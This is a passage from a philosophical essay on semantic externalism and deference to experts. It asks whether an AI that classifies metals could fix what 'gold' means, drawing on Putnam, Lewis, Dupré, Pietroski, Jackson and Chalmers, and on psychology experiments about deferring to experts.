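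Cappelen and Deutsch think this still includes the wrong people. They imagine a leading authority on arthritis who speaks English as a second language and wrongly believes that "arthritis" covers conditions outside the joints. Her mistake does not change what English speakers mean. Specialists who are native speakers could make similar mistakes, for instance if they used a Latin term among themselves and were careless with the everyday word. Counting only specialists who use "arthritis" correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the word must then already have a correct use that doesn't depend on theirs.

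Even an AI that knew more about arthritis than any rheumatologist, and never misused the English or the Mandarin word for it, would not fix the meaning of either word. If it were trained on text in many languages, it would have none of the gaps that disqualified the human candidates. But using "arthritis" correctly means applying it to the condition that the English word already stands for, so the AI's correct use depends on a meaning that something else has fixed.

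A defender could instead pick out the AI by naming one particular system and letting "arthritis" apply to whatever that system applies it to. This avoids the circle, but the system's slips would then change the word's meaning, which is the same problem that made the careless authority a bad candidate. A multilingual system raises a further difficulty. It might call a patient's condition "arthritis" in an English conversation but not apply the corresponding Mandarin word in a Mandarin one, though its knowledge of the disease is the same in both. An examiner would have to look at how English and Mandarin speakers use the two words to find out whether the system has misused one of them or the words differ in meaning.

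### Speakers who follow the wrong people

Cappelen and Deutsch also argue that speakers can refer to a kind without deferring to its experts. They model their cases on Kripke's, in which people refer to Gödel despite having false beliefs about him. A man who distrusts Western medicine may share everyone else's idea of what an expert is but think that religious gurus, not doctors, are the experts on arthritis. He defers to the gurus, yet when he says his arthritis is worse, he is still talking about arthritis.

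A speaker might know who the experts are but misunderstand what deferring to them involves, thinking, for instance, that it is enough to say "yes" to whatever they say. Cappelen and Deutsch admit that they do not know what deference is themselves, and they take this to support their point, since they still manage to refer to arthritis. Another speaker might understand both expertise and deference but refuse on principle to defer to experts because she thinks they serve an unjust society. She can still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis.

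Some subjects, such as tallness, have no experts, yet people talk about them without trouble. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the rest of us would have gone on using "quotation" to refer to quotation. These examples are less useful here because neither tallness nor quotation is a natural kind. The cases of the guru's follower and the rebel involve a real disease with real experts, and they apply directly to AI. A jeweller who had never heard of the best metal-sorting AI, or who refused to listen to it, would still mean gold by "gold".

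Cappelen and Deutsch argue that deference isn't enough for sharing a meaning, whether or not it is necessary. Suppose Bob means cat by "dog", and Max decides to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means. When Max says "I own a dog", he has not said that he owns a cat, even if Bob knows far more about both animals. By the same reasoning, one person's decision to follow an AI's use of "gold" would not give that person's word the AI's meaning.

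The example shows little about what happens when a whole community changes its usage over many years, and Cappelen and Deutsch do not rule out that the community's words could come to refer to something new. In a real case, "Madagascar" came to refer to the island because Marco Polo and others misunderstood what local speakers used the name for, though nobody decided to stop following the local usage. So people can change a word's reference even when they intend to preserve it, and whoever misleads them needs no authority over the word.

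Pure externalism also rejects Kripke's milder requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference. Cappelen and Deutsch describe an anarchist, also called Alfred, whose neighbour says that her newborn, Alpha, often wakes at night. Alfred has read *Naming and Necessity* and has trained himself never to form this intention. He still refers to the child when he complains that Alpha makes a ruckus. If someone objects that real deference shows in behaviour, Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Alfred will avoid whatever behaviour the objector names.

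This reply is less convincing than the case of the gurus. If nothing the neighbours said about Alpha ever affected what Alfred said, we would have reason to doubt that he was using their name. But the argument about experts doesn't depend on the anarchist, because speakers could need to follow their community without needing to follow its specialists. The anarchist matters more for language models. If he refers to Alpha, then a model may refer to gold without intending to preserve anyone's reference, and its statements could be ordinary testimony.

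### Experts as instruments

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar view of experts from a theory of thought. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor (1994) holds that people use experts as instruments, much as they use litmus paper. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain that on his theory the content of a thought consists only of causal or lawlike relations between the mind and the world, so a thought is about elms because it stands in the right relation to elms. Rupert, in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, observes that theories of this type give social interaction only a minor role.

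Putnam admitted that he could not tell elms from beeches, and neither could Fodor. This looks like trouble for such a theory, because if Fodor's thoughts about elms responded to beeches in just the same way, it would be unclear what made them thoughts about elms. The comparison with litmus paper is meant to solve this. Someone who cannot tell whether a liquid is an acid can dip litmus paper in it and see whether the paper turns red. The paper connects her thoughts about acids with acids, and nobody thinks it has authority over the word "acid". A botanist connects Fodor's thoughts about elms with elms in the same way.

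If experts only supply evidence, they don't have to speak the same language as the people who rely on them. With an interpreter, the rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin would serve an English patient as well as any other doctor, and a machine that used no words could serve too. Identifying the experts then becomes the ordinary problem of finding out who, or what, is reliable.

An instrument can also be broken. Acid fumes in a storeroom will turn litmus paper red before anyone dips it, and a chemist who then tested tap water with it would not conclude that water is an acid. In the example of the 100 metal samples, a faulty sensor could explain some of the 15 samples that only the AI calls gold. If the AI is an instrument, the chemists can investigate this possibility, as they would with a spectrometer. The policy of counting as gold whatever the AI calls gold rules this possibility out.

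Calling an instrument broken assumes that it should have detected something, and it is harder for Fodor to say what that is than the comparison suggests. If everyone relied on one AI to identify gold, and it responded in a lawlike way both to gold and to a rare look-alike, people's thoughts about gold would be connected with both metals. If content is only this connection, "gold" would also cover the look-alike, and the AI would have made no mistake.

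In earlier work, Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Look-alikes make people think of gold only because gold itself does, while gold would still make people think of gold even if look-alikes did not. This proposal gives the right result if people knew gold first and adopted the AI because it was good at finding gold. Its implications are much less clear for a community that has only ever encountered gold through the AI.

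### What defenders of deference can reply

Sanford Goldberg connects the two kinds of deference that Cappelen and Deutsch separate. In *Experts, semantic and epistemic* (2009), he argues that people have good reason to defer to others about words because so much of what they know comes from what others tell them. According to a review, his earlier book *Anti-Individualism* also bases semantic deference on our extensive and reliable dependence on the word of others.

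Suppose the doctor of Burge's patient tells him that a drug relieves arthritis. If he understood the word in his own mistaken way, he would believe that the drug relieves pain in the thigh, which the doctor never said and may know to be false. To learn from her, he has to use the word by the same standard she does.

This is a good reason for speaker and listener to mean the same thing, but it does not show that the listener should take the meaning from the speaker. Both may take it from the language they share, as Cappelen and Deutsch would say of the doctor and the patient. Similarly, a chemist who wants to learn from an AI needs to mean the same thing by "gold" as the AI does. She could adopt the AI's meaning or make sure the AI keeps to hers, and Goldberg's argument gives no reason to prefer either.

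A different reply makes deference part of the speaker's own understanding of a word. Schroeter and Schroeter describe this reply but do not accept it. If Putnam is ready to let botanists correct him, his own criterion for being an elm may be that a tree satisfies whatever criteria the relevant experts associate with "elm". Philosophers who give this reply, such as David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, consider what a speaker would conclude after ideal reflection on a full description of the world, including facts about other speakers. The guru's follower then seems less of a problem for the view, because if he were told everything about gurus, doctors and joints, he might well side with the doctors, whatever he now thinks about who the experts are.

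On this account, an AI could help fix what a person means by "gold", but only if that person would let it do so after learning everything about how it worked. The answer could differ from person to person, and it would differ between experts and others, since a botanist does not identify elms by asking what botanists think. If people share a concept only when they have the same criterion, Putnam and the botanist do not share the concept of an elm, although they often seem to talk about elms together. Schroeter and Schroeter prefer to say that causal and historical links between people's thoughts are part of what makes them share a concept. This brings them close to pure externalism, though their account concerns concepts as well as reference.

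De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, defend semantic deference but argue that what speakers defer to varies by word. For some words, including "arthritis" on their reading of Burge, speakers defer to a definition given by experts. For "game", they defer to the usage of the whole community, because no expert definition governs the word. For "water", they defer to the nature of the stuff itself. They can't consult that nature directly, so they defer provisionally to the people best qualified to investigate it. This deference extends from present experts to future ones who will know more, and finally to the "ultimate experts", who will have the last word in the investigation and who stand in for reality.

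This also helps with the guru's follower. De Brabanter and Leclercq note that people defer to dictionaries, parents and trusted relatives too, but only because they believe those sources defer to the right source. The follower may trust his guru as a guide to what arthritis really is. If so, he and his doctor defer to the same thing by different routes.

However, the reply does little to help defenders of the first position. For kind terms, De Brabanter and Leclercq say that experts are only in charge of "keeping track" of what speakers first pointed to and studying it as accurately as possible. An AI could take over that job. If it became an ultimate expert, its use of "gold" would match the metal exactly, and following the AI would give the same results as following nature. But it would have that status because it was right about gold, and nobody could be sure it was right until the investigation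 was over.

### If experts don't fix the extension, what does?

Pure externalism explains how a jeweller and a chemist can refer to the same metal, but it explains much less about why they refer to that metal rather than something else their samples have in common. A gold ring is a sample of gold, but also of metal, solid matter and jewellery. A person who points to it and introduces the word "gold" has to be naming it as one of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as". Ostertag's question of why "water" does not refer to oxygen is a version of it.

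More samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. A lump of iron shows that "gold" does not apply to every metal, and a brass ring shows that it does not apply to all yellow jewellery. But some groupings coincide in everything people have come across. Natural gold consists of a single isotope, gold-197, whose atoms have 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Probably nobody had handled any other kind until physicists made other isotopes in the twentieth century. So until then, the word's causal history led back equally to the element and to the isotope. Chemists call gold-198 gold, and hardly anyone thinks they are misusing the word, but the old samples alone can't explain why.

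Cappelen and Deutsch would probably decline to give a general answer. They adopt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's suggestion that causal relations join many different events into the history of one word, as they join events into the life of a person. Like Kripke, they doubt that anyone can analyse reference without already relying on the notion of reference. Their modesty is justified when the question is whether experts are needed, but it is less satisfying for an examiner who wants to know which of 20 disputed samples the word covers.

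One common answer is that whoever introduces a word has some idea of the sort of thing they are naming. Putnam's teacher, pointing to a glass, means the liquid and not the glass. The speaker's mind then helps fix reference, which most externalists can accept if its role is small. But something must also fix the reference of words such as "liquid" and "metal", and the thought "this metal" doesn't distinguish an element from its only natural isotope.

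Fodor's theory faces a more extreme case from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as its attached ears, so causal relations to rabbits can't explain why "rabbit" means the whole animal. Brook and Stainton describe how Fodor also tests which inferences a speaker accepts. If "rabbit" means a whole rabbit, the speaker should never agree that something is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. If both phrases were about parts, she should sometimes agree, because an ear is part of the rabbit and part of its front half.

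The test uses how a speaker combines her words, in addition to causal connections with the world. An examiner could put the same questions to a language model, and the answers might show whether it was talking about wholes or parts. The questions would not help with "gold" in 1750, when no speaker had any view on whether something could be gold without being gold-197.

### Lewis on natural groupings

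The American philosopher David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some groupings of things are more natural than others, and that this feature of the world helps determine what words refer to. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other. Electrons all have the same charge, for example, while the things that are either electrons or on Lewis's desk have little in common. Lewis treated the basic properties of physics as perfectly natural, and other properties as less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the basic ones.

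Lewis was partly answering a later argument of Putnam's, that if reference only had to make our theory of the world true, countless bizarre ways of assigning things to words would qualify. Lewis replied that reference depends both on how well a candidate fits the way people use a word and on how natural the candidate is. On this view, bizarre groupings might fit people's use as well as sensible ones do, but they are less natural, and so less eligible to be what the word refers to.

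Both naturalness and fit with usage matter. Naturalness alone might make "water" refer to oxygen, which is arguably more natural than H2O because it is an element and water is a compound. But people do not call air "water", and would not call pure oxygen that either, so H2O fits their usage far better. The element gold is a better candidate for "gold" than a grouping such as "gold, or anything yellow in the king's treasury", however well that grouping fits a particular court's usage, because the element is more natural. The choice between the element and the isotope is harder, because both are fairly natural. Chemical behaviour depends almost entirely on the number of protons, which may be why the element seems the better candidate for a word that people used in trade and metalwork.

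The view that experts supply evidence can therefore answer the examiner's question. If the AI has found a real kind and nothing comparably natural fits the chemists' practice better, "gold" may refer to that kind, in which case the chemists have misjudged the 20 disputed samples. If an equally natural kind matches the chemists' judgments on 97 of the 100 samples, Lewis's account favours that kind, and the AI is wrong about most of the disputed samples. In both cases the AI's report would be evidence, but it would not settle what "gold" refers to.

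Lewis did not say how much naturalness it takes to outweigh a given amount of misfit. It is also not obvious why reference should favour natural groupings at all. If it does so only because people intend to talk about real kinds, then their intentions partly determine what their words refer to. Lewis held that naturalness limits reference whatever people intend, which explains more but is harder to support with evidence. His account is also about what words refer to, not how anyone finds out. If a natural kind had a boundary that only an AI could detect, "gold" might refer to that kind while every human chemist put the boundary elsewhere.

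### Whether different learners find the same kinds

The natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI safety research, holds that different learners studying the same world tend to converge on the same categories. Lewis's claim is about reference and could be true even if nobody ever noticed the natural groupings, whereas this hypothesis is about which categories learners come to recognise. If both are true, an AI that learned about metals in its own way would probably arrive at the kind that people call gold. People and the AI could then mean the same thing by the word without either deferring to the other.

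John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that if the hypothesis is broadly right, a strong AI can represent most human concepts accurately and fairly briefly in its own terms. If the hypothesis fails badly, an accurate translation of a human concept might be too long for the AI to hold, and even instructions in plain English would not reliably mean to the AI what they mean to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, expects AI systems to think in concepts very unlike ours. Wentworth gives that view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

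Human and AI concepts are most likely to converge on natural kinds. One commenter who shares the worry about alien concepts told Wentworth that they would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. The commenter expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", because an AI may have nothing like human effort. By that standard, "gold" should be much more likely than most words to match an AI's concept. Biological species are less certain, since biologists themselves group organisms differently for different purposes.

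Experiments that Rishi Jha and colleagues reported in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) support the hypothesis to some extent. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. Each model produces its own, and lists from different models can't be compared directly. Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both models. The translations came close to what the second model would have produced, even when the models differed in design and training data. This would be hard to explain if each model organised meanings in its own way.

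Other results from the same year count against it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. They used the same model and data each time and changed only the random starting numbers, but the autoencoders picked out different features. In one large example, only about 30 per cent were shared. Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' groupings of words with human categories from classic psychology experiments. The models reproduced the broad categories but did less well on finer distinctions, such as how typical an item is of its category.

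None of these findings bears directly on natural kinds. The differences that Paulo and Belrose found may come from the tools rather than the model. Judging how typical a bird is also differs from judging whether an animal is a bird, since a penguin is a bird however untypical it seems. The supporting evidence has a more serious weakness, because the models that Jha and colleagues compared all learned from text written by people, who had already sorted the world into gold, water and elms. Two models could agree because they had learned our categories, even if those categories were not especially natural.

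Convergence would be better evidence if the learners were more independent. If an AI that had learned only from measurements of metals, without ever seeing human text, drew the same boundary as the chemists, that would be a good reason to think the boundary was real. If several such systems agreed on a different boundary, the chemists would have reason to think they had missed something about their samples, though they would first have to rule out a fault common to all the systems' measurements.

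## The case for keeping human usage as the standard

Suppose several AI systems learn about metals independently and all draw the same boundary, one that is real but that no chemist has drawn. People could accept that the boundary is real and still ask why they should change what they call "gold" to match it. A jeweller who sells an 18-carat ring as gold knows that a quarter of its weight is other metals. A chemist would call the ring an alloy. Neither is wrong about metals, and the chemist's greater knowledge gives the jeweller no reason to change the label. Defenders of the third position would treat an AI like the chemist. It may know far more about metals than any human, but "gold" still refers to whatever people use the word for.

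### Everyday words for plants and animals

The philosopher of biology John Dupré made a similar argument about organisms in *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981). At the time, botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks and florists did not call onions lilies. Dupré saw no error in that, because cooks and florists had different reasons from botanists for sorting plants. Botanists have since moved onions and garlic into the same family as daffodils, which gave florists no reason to change their usage. Many other everyday words also don't match biological groups. Timber merchants use "cedar" for wood from several genera, and no biological group includes all moths but excludes butterflies.

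Dupré thinks these groupings reflect real differences. Onions, for example, smell and taste different from lilies. On his view, which he named promiscuous realism, nature contains many real similarities, and people with different purposes can sort the same organisms in different ways without any of them being wrong. If so, it makes little sense to defer to "the best classifier" on what a word means without saying what the classification is for. An AI that worked out the ancestry of every plant would be a better botanist than any human, but its findings would not show that cooks use "onion" incorrectly.

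Sometimes people need the scientist's classification for their own everyday purposes. A mushroom picker who asks whether she has found a death cap wants to know the biological species, because a look-alike may be good to eat and the death cap can kill her. Dupré's argument is also weaker for chemical terms such as "gold" than for names of organisms such as "onion". The psychologist Nick Braisby notes in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (2003) that Dupré and others have denied that biological species have essences, but that there are no similar arguments about the periodic table.

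### Tea, tap water and the sea

The linguist Noam Chomsky extended the argument to water, the chemical kind in Putnam's own example. If someone fills a cup with water from the tap and dips a tea bag into it, the cup then holds tea. Suppose a water company has put tea into a reservoir, perhaps to purify the supply, and someone fills a second cup from a tap connected to it. According to Chomsky, the second cup holds water, even if a chemist could not distinguish its contents from those of the first. The difference depends on how the tea got there and what people wanted it for.

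In *Semantic Internalism*, Pietroski backs up Chomsky's example with measurements. He had a laboratory test the water from his well, and took most of the other figures from the US Department of Agriculture.

| Liquid | H2O (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Club soda | 99.9 |
| Tea | 99.7 |
| Diet cola | 99.54 |
| Water from Pietroski's well | 99.4 |
| Coffee | 99.39 |
| Ocean water of average salinity | 96.5 |
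| Bud Light beer | 95.0 |
| Distilled vinegar | 94.78 |

Putnam held that water is H2O but allowed for impurities. However, no minimum percentage of H2O separates the liquids that people call water from the rest, because any minimum low enough to include seawater also includes tea, coffee and diet cola. Putnam's defenders could say that some impurities matter more than others. Pietroski asks why, in that case, tap water with fluoride in it still counts as water when a soft drink with flavouring in it doesn't, and chemistry alone can't answer that.

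Pietroski concludes that "water" is polysemous, meaning that it has several related uses, just as "book" can refer to a heavy object or to the text a critic reviews. In one use, "water" expresses a scientific concept that applies only to H2O, give or take some stated level of impurity. In others, it applies to stuff that people drink, swim in or find in rivers. He imagines a planet where everything people call "mud" happens to have the same molecular structure. Scientists there could add a strict scientific concept of mud to the one they grew up with, and ordinary speakers might defer to them if mud became valuable. But the scientists could still visit Earth and correctly call our very mixed mud "mud". Similarly, Pietroski thinks we kept our everyday concept of water after discovering that water is H2O.

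Pietroski and Chomsky go further and deny that "water" has an extension at all. A person can use the word on some occasion to say something true or false, but the word itself has no single set of things it applies to. AI systems could still be good at using the word, since a language model may know a great deal about why people put tea in cups. But being right about "water" would then depend partly on understanding people.

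Putnam's defenders can reasonably reply that both cups contain water and one also contains tea, so "that's water" is true of the cup of tea but unhelpful, because the speaker could have been more specific. This reply keeps the link between "water" and H2O. But it would be awkward in a truthfulness check, because the examiner would have to accept "this is water" as a true description of a cup of coffee.

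### What people would say if they knew the facts

Dupré and Pietroski rely on how people use words now, while Frank Jackson and David Chalmers rely on how people would use them if they knew more. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), they argue that someone who understands a word, reasons well and has enough information about the world can work out what the word applies to, even if she can't define it. Nobody in 1750 could have defined water as H2O, but Oscar could have concluded that water was H2O if he had been given a full description of the liquid that fills Earth's rivers and falls as rain, including its chemical structure. His duplicate could have concluded from a description of Twin Earth that what he called "water" was XYZ.

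Chalmers represents this ability as a function, which he calls the word's primary intension. Its input is a full description of how the world might turn out to be, including the speaker's own place in it. Its output is the set of things the speaker would apply the word to if she accepted the description as true. The two Oscars have the same function, but their different surroundings give it different inputs, so its output is H2O for one and XYZ for the other. Jackson and Chalmers can therefore agree with Putnam about what the two men refer to. They add that something about the speakers explains why their surroundings affect what they refer to in this way.

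On this account, an AI supplies information and people still apply the word, though they may use that information to correct their earlier sorting. In the example of the 100 metal samples, suppose the AI explains to the chemists which structural feature its 80 samples share. The chemists might say that the 15 samples they had rejected were gold all along and that the 5 they alone had accepted were not, so they had been wrong about all 20. Given the same explanation, they might instead say that the feature is interesting but has nothing to do with what they meant by "gold", in which case the AI would be wrong about all 20.

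Externalists often doubt that people can learn much about their concept of water just by thinking, on the grounds that scientists have to discover what water is. In *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, Haukioja separates this doubt from the further doubt that reflection can even tell people what fixes the reference of their words. He questions the second doubt, and Putnam's own method supports him. Putnam described two planets and expected readers to recognise what "water" refers to on each, which they could do only if they already had some grasp of how its reference depends on the facts.

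Relying on what people would say has two problems. First, people are disposed to make mistakes. A tired assayer, for example, may be disposed to accept a good fake. Jackson and Chalmers exclude such cases by considering only ideal reflection, but they then have to explain what makes reflection ideal without saying that it gets the right answer. Second, different people might reach different conclusions from the same facts. If half the chemists would accept the AI's boundary and half would reject it, it is unclear whose disposition settles what "gold" refers to when they talk to each other.

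### How ordinary speakers respond to experts

Psychologists have found this sort of disagreement among ordinary speakers. Much of their work tests psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe a thing's hidden structure determines what kind of thing it is. If people believe this, they should accept correction from scientists who know about the structure.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1990 study by Barbara Malt, which Braisby summarises. Malt described objects halfway between two categories and asked people how they would decide what to call them. For natural kinds, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, 75 per cent chose to ask an expert. For artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63 per cent chose to call it whichever they wanted. Malt recorded only what people said they would do, so those who chose to ask an expert might still have ignored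 the answer.

Malt's better-known study, *Water is not H2O* (1994), compared which liquids people call water with how much H2O they think those liquids contain. Participants estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water 83 per cent, according to Tobia, Newman and Knobe in *Water is and is not H2O*. Both estimates are well below the true figures, but the comparison depends only on what participants believed. If they classified liquids by H2O content alone, they should have been more willing to apply the word "water" to tea than to salt water. They were also less likely to count tears than pond water as a type of water, though they thought tears contained more H2O.

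Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, tested directly whether people change their verdicts to match an expert's. He asked psychology students at the Open University in Britain to imagine that they had bought an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and learned from the packaging that it was genetically modified. It looked, felt, smelled and tasted the same as usual. In a first study with 68 students, almost everyone still counted a food as an apple or a salmon if the packaging said only "genetically modified". When around half or nearly all of the food's genetic material came from other species, only about half the answers were that it still counted.

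Braisby then told 90 other students what "most biologists" said about each food, and told another 62 what most shoppers said. The table gives the percentage of answers in which students counted the food as a member of the kind.

| Change to the food | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 87.5 | 24.4 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
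| Half its genes from the same group (for salmon, other fish) | 85.8 | 23.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| Half its genes from outside the group | 62.9 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 31.2 |

For food described only as "genetically modified", whether biologists said yes or no made a difference of 63 percentage points to the answers, compared with 23 for shoppers. But many answers went against the biologists, and shoppers had some influence despite having no special knowledge of genes. One student commented that what counts as an apple depends on how it looks and tastes to ordinary people, not on biologists.

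Braisby's 2003 experiments on vitamin C, salt, water and soap are closer to Putnam's examples. Each experiment had 60 students, who read, for instance, that a manufacturer had transformed bottled water so thoroughly that it needed a new chemical formula. Each student judged all four substances, once after learning that most chemists counted the substance as a member of the kind and once after learning that they didn't. The students gave an average of 3.0 positive answers out of 4 when the chemists said yes and 0.4 when they said no. With shoppers in place of chemists, the averages were 1.9 and 1.1. Half the students followed the chemists on every question, while 15 per cent did so with the shoppers.

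Whether a person defers to experts may have little to do with what they know about apples or salt. Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, gave the food scenarios to 40 people, half of them students and half employed local people. Fifty-three per cent always agreed with the biologists and 35 per cent never changed their answer. Everyone also had to find simple shapes hidden in complicated drawings, a test of how far a person relies on the surrounding context. Of those who relied on it more, 89 per cent always deferred to the biologists, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The sample is small, but if following experts were simply part of knowing the word "salmon", it would be odd for it to depend so heavily on how well a person finds hidden shapes.

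### Two senses of "water"

Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested Twin Earth cases on members of the public. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a liquid, metal or animal on Twin Earth that matched water, gold or tigers in every observable way but had a different inner structure. The others read about one that differed in its observable properties as well. Participants could say, for example, that the liquid was water, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was water but ultimately also a sense in which it was "not truly water at all".

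When the liquid seemed just like water, 54 per cent chose the answer with two senses, 25 per cent said that it was not water and 21 per cent said that it was. For gold, the figures were 68, 26 and 6 per cent. Opinion on tigers was more evenly divided, at 42, 37 and 21 per cent. Putnam's answer, that the thing is simply not a member of the kind, was a minority view in all three cases and became the majority view only when the observable properties differed too. But his defenders can point out that 79 per cent of those who read about the water-like liquid accepted at least one sense in which it was not water. The answer with two senses also links that sense to thinking about "what it really means to be water", which is close to Putnam's view.

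In another experiment, with 456 people, participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth substance as water when a town's rules required approval for home pools than when a university had to provide water for a science examination. Tobia and colleagues repeated the comparison with genetically modified salmon, testing 150 people online and 193 from graduate programmes at elite American universities, and again found more agreement in the legal setting. However, participants had read that the fish belonged to a different scientific category and that this made no difference for any other purpose, which comes close to telling them when to call the fish salmon.

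In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon explain results like these by saying that kind terms have two readings. In some conversations a term refers to whatever its causal history leads back to, and in others to whatever fits a description. This would suit Pietroski's view that "water" can express several concepts. But Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit other explanations. A person might choose the two-sense answer because the liquid seems like a borderline case, much as someone might say that a man who is five feet eleven is in a sense tall and in a sense not.

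### What the experiments can show about reference

These experiments measure what people say, so a pure externalist can accept all the results without giving up any claim about reference. If "salmon" refers to a certain kind of fish because of the word's history, people who reject the biologists' verdict may be wrong about which fish are salmon. Cappelen and Deutsch's rebel, who refuses to listen to doctors, still refers to arthritis. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends testing theories of reference against the way people use words rather than their intuitions about reference. Even then, it is far from clear what sort of variation would count against externalism, as Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*.

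The experiments also cannot separate semantic from epistemic deference, since a student who stops calling the modified fish a salmon gives the same answer in either case. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask her whether the biologists could have been wrong. If she says that they could all have misread the genes, her deference is epistemic, because she is treating their judgment as evidence about the fish.

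The results matter more for Jackson and Chalmers, because on their account people's dispositions help determine reference. The evidence is still indirect, since the students learned one fact about a fish and spent a few minutes on a questionnaire, which is far from ideal reflection on all the facts. But the results do make it less likely that all English speakers share one settled disposition and lack only the scientific facts.

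The experts in these experiments were human biologists and chemists, so the results don't directly show whether people would defer to AI systems. A machine might have less influence, because people don't regard it as a member of their community, or more, because they think it has no stake in the answer. Braisby's results with shoppers suggest that a test with AI would also need a comparison group that heard the same verdict from a machine known to have no expertise. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether people were deferring to the AI's knowledge or would have accepted the verdict regardless of expertise.

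### Authority over words as a form of power

If people sometimes follow shoppers about genetics, they do not always defer to whoever knows most. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* ("DoLL" is his abbreviation for "division of linguistic labor"), makes a similar point about whole communities. He argues that botanists who can recognise elms fix what English speakers mean by "elm" only if the community systematically defers to them. If it deferred instead to people who treated elms and beeches as one kind, "elm" and "beech" would presumably apply to the same trees. He thinks Putnam and Burge wrongly assume that people always defer to those who know more.

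Engelhardt's clearest counterexample is *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties, although botanists count them as fruit. Even if the judges had taken bribes and dozens of better-informed lawyers had persuaded nearly everyone that tomatoes should count as fruit, Engelhardt argues, tax officials would still have followed the Court. The Court's position, backed by penalties for anyone who ignored it, gave the ruling its force, so the judges did not need to know more than their critics.

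Engelhardt then argues that social hierarchies have a similar effect on ordinary words. When Burge's doctor corrects the patient's use of "arthritis", the patient ought to accept the correction. If a general norm in a community makes it appropriate for one group to correct another's use of a word, the first group receives semantic deference for that word. Engelhardt's evidence for such norms includes mansplaining, where a man wrongly talks to a woman as though he knows more than she does, and similar behaviour by white people towards others. He concludes that for nearly all English words, deference goes to socially dominant speakers, whether or not they know most about the subject.

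This does not follow as easily as the legal case. A norm can lead people to treat a man's corrections as appropriate, but that does not mean anyone ought to accept them. Engelhardt mentions men with no training in gynaecology who correct women gynaecologists about the words "vulva" and "vagina". If dominant speakers settled what those words apply to, the men would be right about the words, and the women would have much less reason to complain. A pure externalist would say that power affects whom people believe but does not change what their words refer to. The tomato case is also limited, because the Court settled the meaning of a term in tax law and botanists kept their own usage.

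Engelhardt does not discuss AI, but the tomato case suggests that an AI could gain authority over words without knowing more than we do. If customs offices and metal exchanges adopted one system's classifications and penalised anyone who departed from them, the system would control the legal meaning of "gold" even if it was not the best judge of metals, and the company that trained it would have some control too. People therefore have a reason to keep the power to accept or refuse changes to their words, but not a reason to trust existing usage, which, if Engelhardt is right, already reflects who had power over whom.

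### Can a whole community be wrong?

The main objection to the third position is that a community whose usage sets the standard could hardly be wrong about a kind. Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* describes the externalist view, on which a town could call a look-alike "gold" for centuries and be mistaken every time. If "gold" meant whatever the town called gold, that mistake would be impossible, just as it would be for an AI whose own usage fixed the meaning.

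In reply, Pietroski accepts that whole communities have been badly wrong, as when people took stars for holes in the canopy of the sky. He explains such errors by saying that people can use a word to express a scientific concept and be wrong about what that concept applies to. People can also misapply everyday concepts, as when a jeweller unknowingly sells plated brass as gold. But a community can hardly be wrong about whether the stuff it drinks and washes in is water in the everyday sense, and Pietroski and Dupré would not see that as a problem. The difficulty with this reply is that nobody can say the town was wrong about its treasure without first establishing that the townspeople were using "gold" in the scientific sense, and they may never have considered the difference.

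A defender of the argument from power can avoid the objection by claiming less. On Engelhardt's account, dominant groups could not easily be wrong about what their words apply to, though he allows that their concepts could still be bad and that people ought to change them if so. But someone who worries about letting an AI company decide what words mean doesn't have to claim that usage determines what words refer to. She can accept that everyone may be wrong about which samples are gold and still object to anyone changing what "gold" refers to without the agreement of the people who use the word.

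Jackson and Chalmers have the most complete reply. On their account, the townspeople are wrong if they would take back what they said once they knew what their treasure was made of. Everyone can be mistaken for centuries, as long as they would correct themselves on learning the facts. Jackson and Chalmers rule out only a mistake that people would stand by after learning everything relevant and thinking it through. If the townspeople knew all about the two metals and still called both gold, the natural conclusion would be that they had always used the word for both.

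Asking what people would say if they knew the facts works well when they can understand those facts. But an AI might distinguish two metals by a feature too complicated for any chemist to understand. Jackson and Chalmers could then ask what chemists would say if they were clever enough to understand it. But such chemists might think about metals more like the AI than like any human, so their use of "gold" would be a doubtful guide to human usage.

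## Does better science discover what a word meant or change it?

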